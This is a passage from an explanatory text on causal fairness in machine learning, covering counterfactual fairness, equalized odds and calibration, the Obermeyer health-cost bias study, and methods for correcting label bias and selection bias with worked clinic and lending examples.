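Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity in practice. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the criterion, gave conditions under which it implies demographic parity. For example, suppose an input has the form X = αA + e, where the personal part e is independent of A and can be recovered exactly from X and A. A model that uses only e then has the same distribution of outputs in both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are practically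 equivalent, because a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejected this claim and showed that it is easy to modify a predictor so that it loses counterfactual fairness but keeps demographic parity.

The college example suggests that Silva is right about the definitions. A rule is not fair just because it could be modified to become fair. But counterfactual fairness does imply demographic parity in some important cases, and this can have awkward results. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that the implication holds in the Berkeley example if there is no confounding. A college that treated men and women identically within every department would therefore fail counterfactual fairness because more women applied to the departments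 with low admission rates.

### Counterfactual fairness and the three group measures

Anthis and Veitch give conditions under which a model is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies a group fairness measure, so a developer could check counterfactual fairness by measuring a group statistic. They match each of three kinds of bias to one such measure.

| Bias | Path between core features and A | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
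|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | core → Y* → Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on label | core – Y → S ← A | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | core → S ← A | Calibration |

Under measurement error, the recorded label is a collider, so the core features are independent of A unless one conditions on that label. Under selection on label, S opens the path between the core features and A, and conditioning on Y blocks it. Under selection on predictors, the core features and A are associated and Y is not on the path between them, so they are dependent whether or not one conditions on Y. But the only path from A to Y goes through the core features, so people with the same core features have the same chance of the outcome in both groups, which leads to calibration.

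The clinic from the previous section shows why the choice of constraint depends on the cause of a gap. Its file recorded cancer in 30% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Suppose a classifier again catches 80% of true cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. If group 1's labels are wrong and the true rates are equal, the classifier flags 31% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But it appears to violate equalized odds, because it flags 19% of the people recorded as healthy in group 1, some of whom have cancers the clinic missed, and only 10% in group 0. If group 1's cancer patients are missing from the file instead, the same classifier satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because it flags only 24% of group 1. In either case, an auditor who picked the wrong measure would penalise a classifier that treats both groups alike.

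The equivalences depend on the assumptions that the association between A and Y is purely spurious and that nothing in the graph causes A. The data must also be faithful to the graph, meaning that the only independences are those implied by d-separation, and none arise because effects happen to cancel. The college that admitted talented men and untalented women violates faithfulness because sex affects every decision but the effects cancel exactly.

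Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about nature, where effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. It is much less safe for a model trained with a penalty, because training can reduce the penalty by making effects cancel. The equivalence is therefore more useful for auditing a model that was not trained to satisfy the measure.

The equivalence between counterfactual fairness and calibration also requires a prediction that keeps all the information the core features contain about the label, such as a well-estimated probability. A model that gives everyone the same prediction is counterfactually fair, but it is not calibrated if the two groups in the data have different rates of the outcome.

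### When the fair predictor is also the most accurate

Anthis and Veitch also prove that, under two of these biases, a model can be counterfactually fair without losing accuracy on the unbiased target. Under selection on predictors, the counterfactually fair model with the lowest error on the training data is also the most accurate model of any kind on the target. Under selection on label, this holds if the overall rate of Y is the same in the training and target distributions. There is no such simple result for measurement error, because a model that ignores A can still learn the wrong overall rate from wrong labels, by an amount that depends on how the errors arose.

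Their income experiment, introduced in the first section, used the Adult dataset. They assigned people at random to two equal groups and gave A an effect on the inputs by changing the recorded race of most of group 1 to "Other". They then created one biased version of the data for each kind of bias. Their fair predictor averages an uncorrected model's predictions for both possible values of A:

f_fair(X) = P(A = 1) · f(X, 1) + P(A = 0) · f(X, 0).

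Averaging over A removes the direct effect only if the association is purely spurious. In that case, a model given A does not need the group features to make its predictions. A model trained without A may still use them, since it can infer A from the recorded race. The table gives each model's accuracy on the unbiased target.

| Bias in training data | Given X and A | Given X only | Counterfactually fair | Trained on the target |
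|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.31% | 81.14% | 82.04% | 86.74% |
| Selection on label | 85.66% | 86.52% | 86.63% | 86.55% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.00% | 86.98% | 86.99% | 86.80% |

The fair model beat the uncorrected model by 1.7 percentage points under measurement error and by 1.0 point under selection on label. It gained nothing under selection on predictors because, as the previous section explained, that kind of selection leaves nothing to correct. Under selection on label, leaving out A achieves all but 0.11 points of the gain. That difference is probably noise, since a model trained on the target itself came out 0.2 points behind the uncorrected one under selection on predictors. Under measurement error, the fair model still fell 4.7 points short of a model trained on correct labels.

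The experiment supports the equivalences more clearly. The next table shows the size of the fair model's gap between the groups on each measure, where 0 means perfect equality.

| Measure | Under measurement error | Under selection on label | Under selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | 0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | 0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

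For each kind of bias, the gap almost vanishes only on the predicted measure. But the researchers built the biases to fit their graphs, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real data meet its assumptions.

### Robustness to a changing link

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, reach equalized odds from a different starting point, risk invariance. A model is risk-invariant if its expected error is the same on every distribution in a stated family. They consider an anti-causal task with no mixed features and a family in which the link between A and Y varies freely, while the overall rate of Y and the distribution of features among people with a given group and label stay fixed.

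Equalized odds guarantees this. Suppose 30% of patients have cancer, and a classifier misses 20% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups. Its error rate is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%,

however the cancers are divided between the groups. If it missed 10% of cancers in one group and 30% in the other, its error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 16%, depending on which group had more of the cancers.

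Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best risk-invariant model satisfies equalized odds. A model can therefore be both fair by this measure and robust to a changing link, although both properties can reduce accuracy on data like the training data. The best robust model violates demographic parity whenever the two groups have different rates of the condition.

They tested this on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as Y and sex as A. They sampled the training data so that 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men, then varied those shares in the test data from 10% to 95%. An ordinary network did best on data like the training set and got worse quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. The network with a demographic parity penalty learned the opposite dependence on sex. It used the signs of sex to offset the signs of disease, to equalise its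 outputs across groups with different pneumonia rates.

The equalized odds penalty did better but still left some dependence on sex. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to small samples, because the penalty compares men and women separately within each label. In a batch of 64 images with these proportions, only about two would show men with pneumonia. A version that reweights the data before comparing the groups was more stable.

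This result would not hold for every anti-causal task. For example, some heart conditions look very different in children's and adults' electrocardiograms, so those features depend on both the condition and the patient's age. The result also requires training data with every combination of group and label that will occur when the model is used.

### Can race be a cause?

All the counterfactual definitions assume that it makes sense to change a person's group and let everything that depends on it change too. US courts and social scientists often reason this way. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many regard audit studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. In these studies, researchers vary a sign of race, such as the name on a job application.

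Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong because it assumes race can be changed while everything else stays the same. On the view that slavery, segregation, immigration law and similar institutions created racial categories, race is not a separate trait like skin colour or a name. It shapes what a person's other characteristics mean, so two people cannot be identical in everything except race. The more common objection is that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop. She thinks researchers can get around this practical problem, as Eddie Murphy did in a comedy sketch by wearing makeup to see how New York would treat him as a white man. On her account, deciding whether an act is discriminatory requires a theory of what the categories are and a moral theory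 of what is fair, and no causal effect can replace either.

One reply is to study perceived race instead. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference, and they examine whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination. Even if it is, this approach suits decisions by someone who reads an application or an annotator who labels a photograph. It doesn't cover the ways race affects schooling, health or arrest records long before anyone collects the data.

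Another reply is to separate fair causal paths from unfair ones. This takes more account of social institutions, but as Phenomenal World (2019) pointed out, the method still begins by changing the value of race at the top of a causal diagram.

The most effective reply to Kohler-Hausmann's objection is to use a constraint that doesn't rely on counterfactuals. Makar and D'Amour chose risk invariance partly for this reason. Their proof requires only that, for example, X-rays of women with pneumonia look the same in training and in use. It doesn't depend on what a woman's X-ray would have looked like if she were a man. The objection is therefore strong against claims that a model is counterfactually fair to a particular person with respect to race, but much weaker against equalized odds as a safeguard against a changing link. It also has little force when A is a scanner or a hospital, which someone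 could actually change. Without the counterfactual, however, the constraint shows only that a model's accuracy is stable, not that the model is fair.

### What causal fairness can cost

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) objects to the consequences of causal fairness. It simulates 100,000 applicants to a college that has limited places and knows only each applicant's race and test score. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and the test score. Preparation affects whether a student would graduate.

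For each causal definition they examined, another policy with the same number of places would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group than the policy that satisfied the definition. Anyone who values both aims, in whatever proportion, would prefer the alternative. They prove that this happens for almost every distribution under most of the definitions.

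Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme consequence because it required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. Suppose one applicant has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires the same average chance across all the scores this applicant might have had as a member of the other group. None of those chances can exceed the maximum, so they must all equal it. If the applicant might have had any score at all, everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance, and the same argument applied to that group extends this to everyone in the applicant's own group. A path-specific version that banned only the effect of opportunities on scores also required equal chances for all applicants.

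The three-part split of features explains the counterfactual case more simply. A fair model may use only core features, and this college has none. The test score is a mixed feature, tied both to race and to the chance of graduating. When Nilforoshan and colleagues consider adding age, which race does not affect, the fair policies admit people by age alone.

There is an exception when belonging to one group lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points. The college can then set the groups' thresholds that many points apart. This is the same kind of repair as Chiappa's correction of biased interview ratings. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

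Their theorem is compatible with the finding that a fair model can be the most accurate on an unbiased target, because Anthis and Veitch assume a purely spurious association, whereas in the college example race affects preparation, which affects graduation. Veitch and colleagues had already noted that an invariant model discards mixed features even if they would improve predictions in every possible target. In their example, an input equals 1 only when both A and Y equal 1. A 1 therefore proves that Y is 1, but an invariant model has to ignore the input and give everyone the same prediction.

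Counterfactual fairness is therefore a poor constraint wherever most of the useful information is mixed. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest choosing policies by their expected consequences instead, with diversity stated openly as one of the aims. That avoids the lottery, but it requires estimates of what each decision would cause and agreement on how many graduates to give up for a more diverse class.

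## What can be done when labels are wrong for one group?

American health systems offer extra nursing time and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to decide whom to enroll. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used program, which Baumann describes as favoring white patients. The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next. It did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra help.

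The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the program's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The program underestimated Black patients' needs because they cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference in cost, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and lower trust in the health system.

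One simulation replaced healthier white patients above the enrollment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrollments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

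| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The software's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

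This is strong evidence that a better label can correct most of the bias. But the new label may still be biased. A chronic condition counts only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care could still look healthier than they are.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Sometimes no better label exists, but the developer knows roughly how often the current one is wrong. In the skin clinic example, group 1 had 210 true cancers and the file recorded 140 of them, so a true cancer had a two-thirds chance of a cancer label. Call this chance r. If no healthy patient has a cancer label, then

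P(Y = 1 | X, A) = r · P(Y* = 1 | X, A).

Dividing by r gives the correction:

P(Y* = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X, A) / r.

Suppose a model trained on the file gives a patient in group 1 a 0.4 chance of a cancer label. The patient's true chance of cancer is 0.4 ÷ (2/3) = 0.6. A clinic that refers everyone above 0.5 would miss this patient without the correction.

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Let q be the chance that a healthy member of the group has a cancer label. Positive labels then come from both true cases and healthy people:

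P(Y = 1 | X, A) = r · P(Y* = 1 | X, A) + q · [1 − P(Y* = 1 | X, A)].

Solving for the true probability gives

P(Y* = 1 | X, A) = [P(Y = 1 | X, A) − q] / (r − q).

If q is 0.1, the correction turns the observed 0.4 into 0.53 instead of 0.6. The closer q is to r, the less information the label carries, and the more the correction magnifies noise. When r − q is 0.2, an error of 0.02 in the observed probability becomes an error of 0.1 in the corrected one.

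A wrong value of r does similar damage. If r is two-thirds but the developer assumes 0.5, the observed 0.4 becomes 0.8 instead of the correct 0.6. If the developer assumes 0.8, it becomes 0.5. And if group 1's labels were right because its true cancer rate is lower, r is 1, and dividing by two-thirds makes every probability in the group 50% too high. A developer may notice that r is far too low if it produces probabilities above 1, but a value that is too high produces no such sign.

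The formula also requires r to be the same for everyone in the group. Suppose the clinic records 90% of obvious cancers but only 40% of faint ones, and group 1 has equal numbers of each. The average r is 0.65. A faint lesion with a true 0.4 chance of cancer has a 0.16 chance of being recorded as cancer, and dividing by the average r raises this only to 0.25. An obvious lesion with a true chance of 0.8 is corrected to 1.11, which is impossible for a probability. A single rate for each group therefore still underestimates the risk for patients whose cancers the clinic misses most often.

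Even a perfect correction does not change how patients rank within a group, because it divides all their probabilities by the same number. The correction matters when the same threshold applies to both groups or when they compete for the same places.

### Where the error rate can come from

The most direct way to estimate r is an audit in which experts re-examine a random sample of cases. *ProbLog4Fairness* calculates that estimating r to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 184 people from the group who truly have the condition. If 30% of the group has it, the clinic would need to re-examine about 613 people at random to find that many. That would be almost all of group 1, so relabeling everyone would take little extra work.

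An audit can be much smaller if there are known to be no false positives, because the recorded cancers do not need to be re-examined. The clinic could re-examine 200 of the 560 patients recorded as healthy and expect to find about 25 cancers. That implies 70 cancers among all 560 and an r of 140/210, or two-thirds. By chance, the estimate of r might range from roughly 0.59 to 0.76. At those extremes, the observed 0.4 would be corrected to 0.68 or 0.53.

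A second annotator can also help estimate r. Suppose a second dermatologist finds 120 cancers in group 1, and the original file records 80 of them. If neither reader makes false positives and they miss cancers independently, r for the file is about 80/120. But two dermatologists with similar training may both miss the same faint lesions. They would then agree more often than independent readers would, and the estimate of r would be too high, so second opinions are least useful when a whole profession shares a bias.

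Another option is to replace the label with a different outcome, as in the health-cost case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a way to choose among the same three candidate labels: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The test used 1,024 patients (3% of the available records), half of them Black and half white, and the paper reports that this sample was large enough to identify the least biased label.

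Some methods use a small set of trustworthy labels without estimating r. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, give more weight to training examples that are compatible with a small reference set. They assume that group membership in the reference set is independent of both the inputs and the label. This implies that the groups have equal true rates, so the reference set would be misleading for a clinic where those rates differ.

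### Building the errors into training

A developer can model the labeling errors during training instead of correcting probabilities afterward. *ProbLog4Fairness* does this with a probabilistic program. Its introductory example is a lender that wrongly rejects 10% of the people in a poor neighborhood who could repay a loan. Mary lives there and could repay, so her chance of getting a loan is 0.9. John could also repay but lives elsewhere, so his chance is 1.

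During training, a neural network estimates the probability of the true label, and the program converts it into the probability of the recorded label. For group 1 in the clinic, the program converts a network output of 0.6 into 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. If 40% of similar photographs in that group have cancer labels, 0.6 is the output that best fits the file. After training, the developer can discard the program and use the network alone.

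The network cannot reliably learn both r and the true probability, because a true probability of 0.6 with an r of two-thirds predicts the same labels as a true probability of 0.5 with an r of 0.8. The paper therefore takes the error rates from outside knowledge or from a sample with both correct and biased labels.

Its first experiments used synthetic datasets of 10,000 people. With the right error rates, the method was nearly as accurate as a network trained on correct labels. In one test, the researchers fixed the probability of label bias at 0.3 and varied the value supplied to the program. Accuracy was highest when the supplied value was right, but small errors made little difference. This is compatible with the large shifts in the clinic example, because accuracy changes only for people whose probability crosses the decision threshold. An application that used the probabilities directly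 would be more sensitive to these errors.

Two tests used real errors. In the first, the dataset contained 856 students' exam results and predictions by human annotators, whom an earlier study had primed to be biased against boys. The method learned from the annotators' predictions and was tested on the real results. It did better than the other corrections, but fell further short of training on correct labels than it had with synthetic data. A simpler program, which assumed that annotators never wrongly predicted a pass, did better still. This may be because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, leaving few cases from which to estimate that error rate.

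The other test used celebrity photographs labeled for whether the mouth was slightly open. Labeling errors were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones, and whether the photograph was blurry. Correcting for any one of these recovered part of the accuracy lost to bad labels, and correcting for all three recovered much more. A program that models errors by a single group attribute can therefore leave many of them uncorrected.

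### Demographic parity as a shortcut

If the group affects only how the condition is recorded, the condition is equally common in each group, and the developer may not need to know r. As the previous section explained, demographic parity is then equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Penalizing departures from parity discourages the model from detecting the group and copying the errors in that group's labels.

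However, parity does not determine what share of each group should be flagged. In the clinic, a classifier could satisfy parity by flagging 30% of both groups, 20% of both, or any other equal share. The correct share is known to be 30% only because group 0's labels are known to be right. A model trained on the combined file with a parity penalty might flag between 20% and 30% of each group, and so miss cancers in both.

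The shortcut does harm if the groups' true rates also differ. In the earlier example of a gap with two causes, group 1's true rate was 24%, but the file recorded 20%. Flagging 30% of the group would flag at least 42 healthy people. Dividing the recorded rate by the correct r, 5/6, gives 24%. When *ProbLog4Fairness* simulated gaps with both causes, the competing corrections wrongly pushed the whole difference between groups toward zero.

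Parity is thus a reasonable choice when there is good evidence that the groups' true rates are equal but not for any particular value of r. A developer who enforces parity without evidence for either is guessing that the true rates are equal.

### More data with the same errors

Collecting more data from a disadvantaged group, a common response to bias, is unreliable when the new labels have the same errors. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested this on seven datasets. The researchers changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data but left the test data unchanged. They then measured the gap in true positive rates, which is how much more often the model correctly identified positive cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. They also tried training without any data from the disadvantaged group.

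The table gives the results in percentage points. The last column shows how much the gap changed when they left the mislabeled group out of training, with the standard deviation over ten runs. A negative number means the mislabeled group did better, relative to the other group, when it was left out.

| Prediction and group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% mislabeled | Change from leaving the group out |
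|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 21 | −1 ± 8 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 43 | −13 ± 6 |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 21 | +2 ± 4 |
| Local crime rate, by race | 33 | 39 | −11 ± 17 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | −1 ± 6 |
| Credit risk, by age | 7 | 10 | −9 ± 17 |
| Chest X-ray findings, by sex | 1 | 9 | +3 ± 3 |
| Skin conditions, by skin tone | 9 | 16 | −5 ± 8 |

Mislabeling widened the gap in seven of the eight cases, and four of the increases were statistically significant. The evidence that adding mislabeled people harms their group is weaker. Six of the eight changes were negative, but only the change for marital status exceeded its standard deviation, and in that case the gap shrank by 7 points even with unaltered labels. It is safer to conclude that adding mislabeled people did not reliably help their group.

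The damage also depended on how easily a model could infer the group from the other inputs. It was large for chest X-rays, where a classifier could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly, and small for employment, where race was much harder to infer. A model that can recognise the group can learn a separate, lower rate of positives for its members. If it cannot, the bad labels tend to reduce the true positive rate in both groups, which leaves a smaller gap between them but does not make the model more accurate. Experiments that mislabel 25% of one group's positives in medical images examine the same dependence.

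The paper proposes a "data bias profile" to warn developers of such problems before they choose a correction. The profile combines three measures: the difference in group sizes, how accurately the inputs predict the group, and how much better a model separates positives from negatives in the advantaged group than in the other. The third measure, which is the sign of label bias, rose with the share of flipped labels in nearly all the datasets, though barely in the reoffending data. It could also rise because a condition is harder to recognise in one group, and the paper acknowledges that numbers alone may not distinguish corrupted data from real differences.

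### Wrong outlines in images

In image segmentation, a model marks the area that an object occupies, and the label is a person's outline of that object. An annotator may consistently draw the outlines too small or too large for one group. A single r can't describe these errors because they are concentrated at the edges.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) took a dataset of 30,000 face images and shrank the outlines in half of the images of women. They trained networks on the altered outlines and tested them on the original ones. The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, as a percentage of their combined area. The gap is the men's score minus the women's.

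| Method | Average overlap | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 5.5 |
| Penalties for demographic parity, equalized odds or both | 92.8–93.0% | 5.6–5.8 |
| Making the groups' internal representations alike | 92.4–93.2% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Methods for noisy labels | 91.5–92.8% | 5.8–7.9 |
| Learning a separate annotation style for each group | 96.8% | 0.5 |

None of the standard methods narrowed the gap. The two fairness penalties may have failed because the equalized odds penalty treated the shrunken outlines as correct, and the demographic parity penalty compared only the average predicted area, which can be equal even if the edges are in the wrong place.

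Parikh and colleagues designed the method that worked. It gives the network each person's group during training, and the network learns adjustments to its internal features that account for how each group's outlines tend to look. When making predictions, it applies the men's adjustments to everyone. Like the correction with r, this method models the group's labeling errors and then removes them, but it requires knowing which group has the better labels instead of how often the labels are wrong. If the outlines differed for a real anatomical reason, the method could erase that difference too.

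An automatic version picks the group with the lower training error as the reference. It reduced the gap only to 4.2 points. A low training error may also just mean that a group's images are easier. When the researchers shrank every woman's outline, the gap was 21.0 points with ordinary training and 8.9 points with the men's style applied to everyone.

Standard methods did better on skin lesions. For this test, the researchers paired half of the darker-skinned patients' images with looser outlines drawn by real annotators. Ordinary training left a gap of 19.6 points, which standard methods reduced to between 13.0 and 14.7 and style-based methods to between 6.2 and 7.0. But the standard methods also lowered average overlap from 81.7% to about 80%. Since the average fell while the gap shrank, results for the better-served group must have worsened, which accounts for part of the smaller gap.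 These figures are less certain than those for faces because the lesion images have no single correct outline.

Parikh and colleagues also tried to detect the errors without correct labels. They trained networks on part of the data, applied them to the rest and counted the places where a confident prediction disagreed with the label. On the face images, the estimated error rate rose from 2.1% with the original outlines to 7.6% when half of the women's outlines were too small. When all of them were too small, it was only 3.1%, because the networks had learned to make the same mistake. This kind of audit works best when enough of the group's labels are still correct.

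### Test sets with the same errors

Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing, so the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. Suppose a perfect classifier finds all 210 cancers in group 1 of the skin clinic. The file records 70 of them as healthy, so the classifier scores 90% on the group, while one that reproduced all the clinic's mistakes would score 100%.

Testing a correction against biased labels can be misleading, as the face experiment shows. When half of the women's outlines were too small, the style-based correction reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. Measured against the biased outlines, the gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0, so a developer with no other test data would probably have rejected the correction. When the researchers increased the share of shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the true gap grew from 5.5 points to 17.0, but the gap measured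 against the biased outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0.

When the researchers tested the student-data models on the annotators' biased predictions instead of the exam results, the competing corrections again appeared to do better than the one that modeled the bias. In the health-cost case, the program looked fair because its scores matched costs for both Black and white patients.

Some measures of a classifier's accuracy can still be estimated from biased test labels. If the clinic makes no false positives and misses cancers at random within a group, the cancers it records are a fair sample of all the group's cancers, so the share of them that a classifier catches is a good estimate of the share it catches overall. The share of flags that are correct will look too low, but dividing it by r, the share of the group's cancers that the clinic records, corrects it. Suppose a classifier flags 217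 people in group 1, and 168 of them have cancer. If r is two-thirds, the clinic will have recorded cancer in about 112 of those flagged, or 52%, and dividing by two-thirds gives the true figure of 77%. If the clinic and the classifier both miss the same faint lesions, the share of cancers caught will also look better than it is.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* recommends prioritizing testing over training when using scarce, high-quality data from disadvantaged groups. That seems sensible when labels are in doubt, because a few hundred carefully checked cases are rarely enough to train a model but can be used to estimate r and to check whether a correction based on that estimate has worked. The developer should use separate cases for these two purposes, since testing on the audit sample could make a poor estimate of r look better than it is.

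## What can be done when people or outcomes are missing from the data?

Training data can be biased by who is included, even when every label is correct. We assume for now that all labels are correct, so Y and Y* are the same. As before, S = 1 marks a person who entered the data. How much of the bias a developer can correct depends on which variables have arrows into S.

| Entry depends on | Graph | What the data still show correctly | What they distort |
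|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A → S | P(X, Y \| A) | P(A), averages over both groups |
| Inputs | X → S | P(Y \| X) | P(X), P(Y), error rates |
| Outcome | Y → S | P(X \| Y), error rates | P(Y), P(Y \| X) |

Suppose half of a clinic's future patients are darker-skinned, but only 100 of the 1,000 patients in its file are. Within each group, the photographs and labels are representative. A developer who knows the true shares can balance the groups by giving each of those 100 patients nine times the weight of a lighter-skinned patient. A model still learns less from 100 examples than from 900, but in the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, this kind of shortage harmed fairness much less than biased labels did. In the simulations of *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), however, reweighting reduced the underestimation of risk in one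 group but introduced it in another.

If a person's chance of being in the data depends on the model's inputs, as when a bank lends mostly to people with high incomes, the data overstates how many applicants would repay. But among people with the same income, the repayment rate is the same in the data as in the population. A model's error rates are less reliable, because the share of good borrowers it turns down depends on how many of them have low incomes, and the data has too few of those.

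Entry that depends on the outcome has the opposite effect. If a clinic misses some cancer patients at random, a classifier still catches the same share of cancers in the file as in the population. But the overall cancer rate is wrong, and so is the chance of cancer for any given photograph. (This is why equalized odds suits selection on the label, while calibration suits selection on predictors.)

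### Recoverable quantities

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) calls a quantity recoverable if the causal graph and the selected data together determine its value. A quantity is not recoverable if two populations that fit the graph could produce the same data but differ in that quantity. For example, the 20% cancer rate in the skin clinic's file for group 1 fits both a true rate of 20% and a true rate of 30% with some cancer patients missing. Collecting more records in the same way would not help, because the file would still show 20%.

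The paper proves that P(Y | X) is recoverable from the file alone if and only if S and Y are independent given X. A developer can check this using d-separation. If the test fails, no method can recover P(Y | X) without further assumptions or outside data.

Case-control studies, which recruit chosen numbers of sick and healthy people, fail the test because the outcome affects who enters the study. Researchers can still recover the odds ratio, which is the odds of disease among people with some feature divided by the odds among people without it. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a condition that identifies every graph in which the odds ratio is recoverable.

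Outside data can rescue P(Y | X) in some other cases. Suppose a variable C, such as age, explains why entry and outcome are associated among people with the same X. If the developer also knows how C varies with X in the whole population, then

P(Y | X) = sum over c of P(Y | X, c, S = 1) · P(c | X).

Suppose that among patients with a certain visual sign, 80% of older patients and 40% of younger ones have cancer. If three-quarters of the patients with the sign in the data are older, the cancer rate in the data is 70%. If only half of the people with the sign in the population are older, the correct rate is 60%. The rates for each age group come from the data, and the proportion of older people comes from a population survey.

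### Inverse-probability weighting

When entry depends only on X and A, weights can make the file resemble the population. The file contains people with inputs x, group a and label y in the proportion

P(x, a, y | S = 1) = P(x, a, y) · P(S = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1).

Rearranging gives

P(x, a, y) = P(x, a, y | S = 1) · P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, a).

Inverse-probability weighting, which weights each person by 1 / P(S = 1 | x, a), therefore restores the population's proportions, since P(S = 1) is the same for everyone.

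Suppose a bank approved everyone with a high credit score and one in five people with a low score. Its file has 200 high scorers, of whom 180 repaid (90%), and 40 low scorers, of whom 20 repaid (50%). The repayment rate in the file is 200 out of 240, or 83%. Each low scorer represents five applicants, so counting each one five times gives 200 low scorers, 100 of them repaying. The weighted repayment rate is 280 out of 400, or 70%.

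The weights did not change the 90% or the 50%. Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that the best unrestricted model is therefore the same in the file and in the population. A developer with a flexible model and plenty of data may not need weights for training. Weights matter more for models too simple to fit everyone well, and for measuring error rates.

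The developer still has to estimate each person's chance of entry. If the bank kept its rejected applications, the developer can train a model to predict approval from X and A. If it kept only the approved ones, the developer needs a separate sample of applicants to see which kinds of people are underrepresented in the file, though this sample doesn't need repayment labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines the weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. This kind of estimator is called doubly robust because it can be correct if either the entry model or the outcome model is correct.

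### Correcting the odds

If the outcome affects entry, the developer can't learn the chance of entry from the inputs. But if the outcome is the only thing that affects entry within a group, a single number is enough to correct the predictions. By Bayes' rule,

odds of Y in the file, given X = true odds of Y, given X × P(S = 1 | Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0).

In the skin clinic, the file includes all of group 1's healthy people but only 7 in 12 of those with cancer. The odds of cancer in the file are therefore 7/12 of the true odds, and multiplying by 12/7 corrects them. The file has 140 people with cancer and 560 healthy people, so the odds are 1/4, a rate of 20%. Multiplying 1/4 by 12/7 gives true odds of 3/7, a rate of 30%.

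The same step corrects individual predictions. Suppose a visual sign appears in 90% of group 1's cancers and 10% of its harmless lesions.

| Group 1 | Cancer with sign | Healthy with sign | Chance of cancer, given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 216 | 56 | 79% |
| File | 126 | 56 | 69% |

The odds given the sign are 126/56 = 2.25 in the file. Multiplying them by 12/7 gives 3.86, or a 79% chance, which matches the chance in the population.

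This correction differs from the one for wrong labels. When the clinic recorded a third of group 1's cancers as healthy, dividing each probability by two-thirds turned 0.4 into 0.6. If the labels are right but only 7 in 12 of the group's cancers entered the file, multiplying the odds by 12/7 turns 0.4 into 0.53. The odds correction can never produce a probability above 1, so even a badly wrong multiplier won't show up as an impossible result.

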